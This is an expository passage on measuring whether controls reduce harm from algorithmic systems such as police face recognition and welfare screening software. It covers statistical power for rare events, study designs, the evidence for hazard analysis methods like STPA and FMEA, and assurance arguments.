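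A control can shift harm to where nobody counts it. If a doctor drops a patient who then overdoses on heroin, the clinic's records show one fewer opioid patient and no overdose. Police who stop using face recognition for minor crimes may rely more on witnesses, who also sometimes identify the wrong person. Arrests that followed a face match would then fall even if total wrongful arrests rose. Evaluators should therefore follow everyone the control could affect, including people who leave the system.

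People also adapt to being measured. Jatho and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. They conclude that controls may become more or less effective over time. For example, if a police force judges face examiners by how many of their leads prove false, an examiner might stop recording doubtful leads and tell the detective about them by phone instead. An evaluation in the first few months could miss this, so the force should repeat it a year or two later.

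Better reporting can hide a reduction in harm. Suppose police wrongly arrest 12 people a year after false face recognition matches, and a quarter of the cases become known, which puts three on record. A new rule halves the wrongful arrests to six. It also requires police to tell defence lawyers about every face search, so half of the cases now become known and there are still three on record.

This problem is worse for organisations that have never counted their errors, because their first honest count will look like a rise in errors. The Dutch city that uses Avola did not track error metrics. De Troya and colleagues think the people who wrote the city's assessment probably lacked expertise or resources, though they say the contractor may have tested the software more carefully than the assessment shows. One remedy is to have the same auditors examine a random sample of old and new cases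 by the same method, so that the error rate doesn't depend on who complains.

Finally, several controls often take effect at once. The Detroit settlement changed searches, lineups and arrests together, so if wrongful arrests in the city fell, it would be unclear which change was responsible. This matters to other cities deciding which controls to adopt, because requiring a second examiner takes staff time on every search, while banning searches for minor crimes saves staff time.

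### When the harm is rare

Chance remains a problem even if an evaluator has dealt with all the other problems. Suppose records show three wrongful arrests a year and a control halves the true rate to 1.5. Three is a high figure for one city, since the ACLU's count for the whole United States is about two a year.

If the arrests are independent, the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution. With a mean of three, about one year in five has at most one arrest, so a single year that low after the control is introduced is very weak evidence that the control reduced harm.

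To find out how many years are enough, it helps to work with square roots. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever the mean, unless the mean is very small. With T years of data before the control and T years after, the expected counts are 3T and 1.5T. The expected gap between their square roots is

√(3T) − √(1.5T) = (1.732 − 1.225) × √T = 0.507 × √T

The standard deviation of that gap is √(¼ + ¼) = 0.707. At the usual 5% level, the observed gap counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the expected gap has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in total:

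0.507 × √T = 2.80 × 0.707 = 1.98

T = (1.98 / 0.507)² ≈ 15

The evaluator needs about 15 years of data before the control and 15 years after it.

A check using counts gives the same answer. Over 15 years, the expected totals are 45 and 22.5. Their square roots are 6.71 and 4.74, a gap of 1.97. The gap has a standard deviation of 0.707, so it must be at least 1.96 × 0.707 = 1.39 to be significant. The expected gap exceeds this by 0.58, or 0.82 standard deviations, which gives a 79% chance of detection. An exact test on the counts is slightly stricter and would need another year or two of data.

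The same method gives the time needed for other rates and effects. Each entry is the length of the period before the control, and the evaluator needs the same again afterwards:

| Recorded events a year before the control | Control prevents a quarter | Control prevents half | Control prevents three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 years | 15 years | 5 years |
| 30 | 7 years | 18 months | 6 months |
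| 300 | 9 months | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |

The ability to detect a reduction in harm depends on the number of events. Detecting a halving of the rate takes about 69 events, 46 before the control and 23 after, whether they accumulate over three decades or four months. Good historical records help only partly, because a city that knew its old rate exactly would still need seven or eight years of new data.

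With two years of data before and two years after the control was introduced, the chance of detecting the halving is less than one in five. A city's report of "no significant change" after two years is therefore very weak evidence that the control failed.

### Study designs that help

Several designs deal with some of these difficulties:

| Design | How it works | Difficulty it addresses |
|---|---|---|
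| Randomised trial | Chance decides which cases or offices get the control | No record of what would have happened without it |
| Staged introduction | Offices adopt the control on different dates | National trends that affect every office |
| Interrupted time series | Evaluators look for a break in a long run of regular measurements | A gradual trend or one unusual year |
| Silent running | The model scores real cases, but nobody sees or acts on the scores | People adapting to the model |
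| Counting near misses | Staff record errors that someone caught before they did harm | Too few cases of actual harm |

A randomised trial gives the clearest comparison, because the two groups differ only by chance and by the control. It can also separate the effects of controls that would otherwise be introduced together. For example, a city could randomly assign half its police stations to use a second examiner and, in a separate draw, half to use the new lineup rule. Some stations would get both controls and some neither, and every station would contribute to both comparisons. This works well if neither control changes the effect of the other.

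Randomising does not make rare harm easier to detect. If a police force with three wrongful arrests a year tried a control in a randomly chosen half of its stations, it would still need data on about 69 cases to detect an effect, which would take 30 years to collect.

In a staged introduction, every office gets the control eventually, which makes the design easier to accept when people believe the control will help. Offices that have not yet started serve as a comparison. The order should be random, because offices that volunteer to go first may already be the most careful.

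An interrupted time series needs no comparison group, so it suits a control that a whole country adopts on the same day. But it needs frequent events. With three arrests a year, the count for a quarter is zero or one about 83% of the time, which is too few to show a change in trend. Monthly figures for refused benefit claims would work much better. The design also fails if something else changes on the same date, such as the law on who can claim.

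Silent running is a good first step because a bad model cannot hurt anyone while nobody sees its output. The Dutch hospital was testing its sepsis alarm this way. Such a test can show how often the alarm would have sounded before doctors suspected an infection, but not whether they would have acted on the alarm or begun to ignore it.

Counting near misses can shorten the time needed to detect a control's effect from decades to weeks. Suppose facial recognition searches produce 300 false leads a year and one in 100 ends in a wrongful arrest. If a control halves the false leads, the drop will be detectable in the records within about eight weeks. Wrongful arrests will also halve, from three a year to 1.5, if the share of false leads that end in one stays the same.

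That condition needs checking. If a prosecutor reviews every arrest request and stops half the bad ones, wrongful arrests will halve while the number of false leads stays at 300. The evaluator would have to count the requests the prosecutor stopped. The count of near misses also depends on people admitting their mistakes, so a force that punishes examiners for false leads will soon record fewer.

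None of these study designs makes up for a bad measure. A flawless trial using the welfare survey would measure precisely how a control affected the answers, even if the answers had little to do with humiliation. Every design also requires extra work to detect harm that moves elsewhere, because somebody has to find the people who left.

### Whether hazard analysis prevents accidents

Researchers who apply safety engineering to machine learning often point to its record in other industries. Jatho and colleagues call that record proven. Rismani and colleagues wrote in their interview study that safety engineering had significantly reduced accidents in fields such as medical devices and aerospace, and cited a single work to support this. They also called on researchers to test how well the methods work for machine learning.

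Flying has become much safer, but it is hard to say how much of the gain came from hazard analysis, because engines, weather forecasts, pilot training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. STPA can account for even less of the gain. Leveson published the accident model behind it in 2004, when flying was already very safe, and engineers had made many of the earlier gains with older methods, including FMEA, which she considers unsuitable for safety.

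Controlled comparisons test something narrower than whether a control reduced harm. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart learned STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident through the failures that could combine to cause it. STPA was the most effective at identifying software safety requirements and fault tree analysis the least, with no significant difference in how easy the methods were to use. The researchers argue that when lives depend on the software, finding more requirements probably matters more than the extra time STPA takes. They planned to repeat the experiment with professionals.

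*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues) found little difference between the two methods. Neither study counted accidents, so both are evidence only about whether an analysis finds hazards. The English hospital study checked FMEA lists against incidents that staff had reported, but it did not test whether the analysis reduced later incidents.

Some safety researchers argue more broadly that organisations put a great deal of effort into safety analyses but seldom test whether the analyses prevent accidents. A long report may even make people less safe if managers find it reassuring and stop looking for problems.

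Defenders reply that serious accidents are too rare for a count to show whether a control worked, and the calculation above strongly supports this point. They add that waiting for proof would leave people unprotected, when changing a design early is often cheap. They also argue that some hazards need no trial. For example, an engineer does not need a comparison group to justify fixing a valve that can release hydrogen into a room with an open flame.

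These replies justify using hazard analysis, but they do not show how much it reduces harm. The reply about rare accidents is much weaker for many machine learning systems than for aircraft. Software that screens benefit claims or job applications may handle thousands of people a year. If it wrongly refuses 300 of them a year, an evaluator could detect a halving of that rate within months.

Welfare software would therefore be a better place to test hazard analysis than aviation. Researchers could take 40 cities that use such software and randomly choose 20 to run an STPA and build the controls that follow from it. The other 20 would spend the same staff time and money on their usual reviews. Independent caseworkers would then reassess a random sample of refusals from every city without knowing which group the city was in. This reassessment would test only the fourth claim. To test the other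 three, the researchers would also have to compare the hazards on each list with past case files, confirm that the cities had built the controls, and audit whether the controls worked as specified.

### Assurance arguments

When the outcomes are too rare to count, the people responsible for a system can still set out their reasons for thinking it safe in an assurance argument, or assurance case, which is a structured set of claims with the evidence for each. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) describes its purpose as answering whether people can be sufficiently certain that a system is acceptably safe, fair or secure. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top.

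For instance, a police force might claim that its officers will not arrest anyone on the strength of a face match alone. The claim could rest on three others:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The records system rejects a warrant request that has no other evidence | Engineers submit 200 test requests without such evidence, and the system rejects them all |
| Officers do not enter false or worthless evidence to get past the check | An outside auditor reads 100 randomly chosen requests and finds none |
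| Officers cannot get a warrant without using the system | The court's list of warrants matches the system's log |

This layout shows where the argument is weakest. If the auditor finds no bad entries in 100 random files, the true share could still be as high as about 3%. The auditor also has to recognise worthless evidence, such as a witness who merely picked the lookalike. The argument does not cover arrests without a warrant, so the force would have to narrow the main claim or add a fourth row.

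Arguments of this kind are most convincing for controls that remove a hazard. If a city deletes its face database, a search of that database can no longer lead to a wrongful arrest, and confirming this does not require 30 years of data. The arguments are least convincing for controls that depend on people staying alert, because an examiner's training is weak evidence of how carefully she looks at her tenth blurry image of the day.

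Jatho and colleagues suggest STPA as a basis for assurance cases because analysts can trace every requirement back to a loss. Zhou and Chen did a version of this in a case study of software that shortlists job applicants for recruiters. Their published example concerns transparency and has eight losses and eleven hazards. One resulting requirement is that the system display an explanation next to each decision, and the supplier can prove that it does so with a demonstration.

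The example also shows how an assurance case can miss the harm. Several of its losses are missing documents, such as records of how the developers trained the algorithm. By Leveson and Thomas's standard, these are missing controls, and the loss would be the resulting harm to an applicant. Job applicants are not one of the seven stakeholder groups. They could count as members of the general public, but Zhou and Chen leave the public out of their model of what each group wants. A supplier could therefore meet all the transparency requirements without improving the process for rejected applicants.

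Zhou and Chen include outside checks. Ethics validators examine the supplier's evidence and continue their discussion with the supplier until they have settled every requirement. A regulator can monitor the process. Zhou and Chen also warn about gaps in evidence and faulty logic, which researchers call assurance weakeners.

A further safeguard is to state in advance what would prove the argument wrong, so that even a single case can be useful evidence. An evaluator needs about 69 wrongful arrests to show that a control has halved them, but one arrest based only on a face match would refute the police force's claim. The force would then have to find out which of the supporting claims was false.
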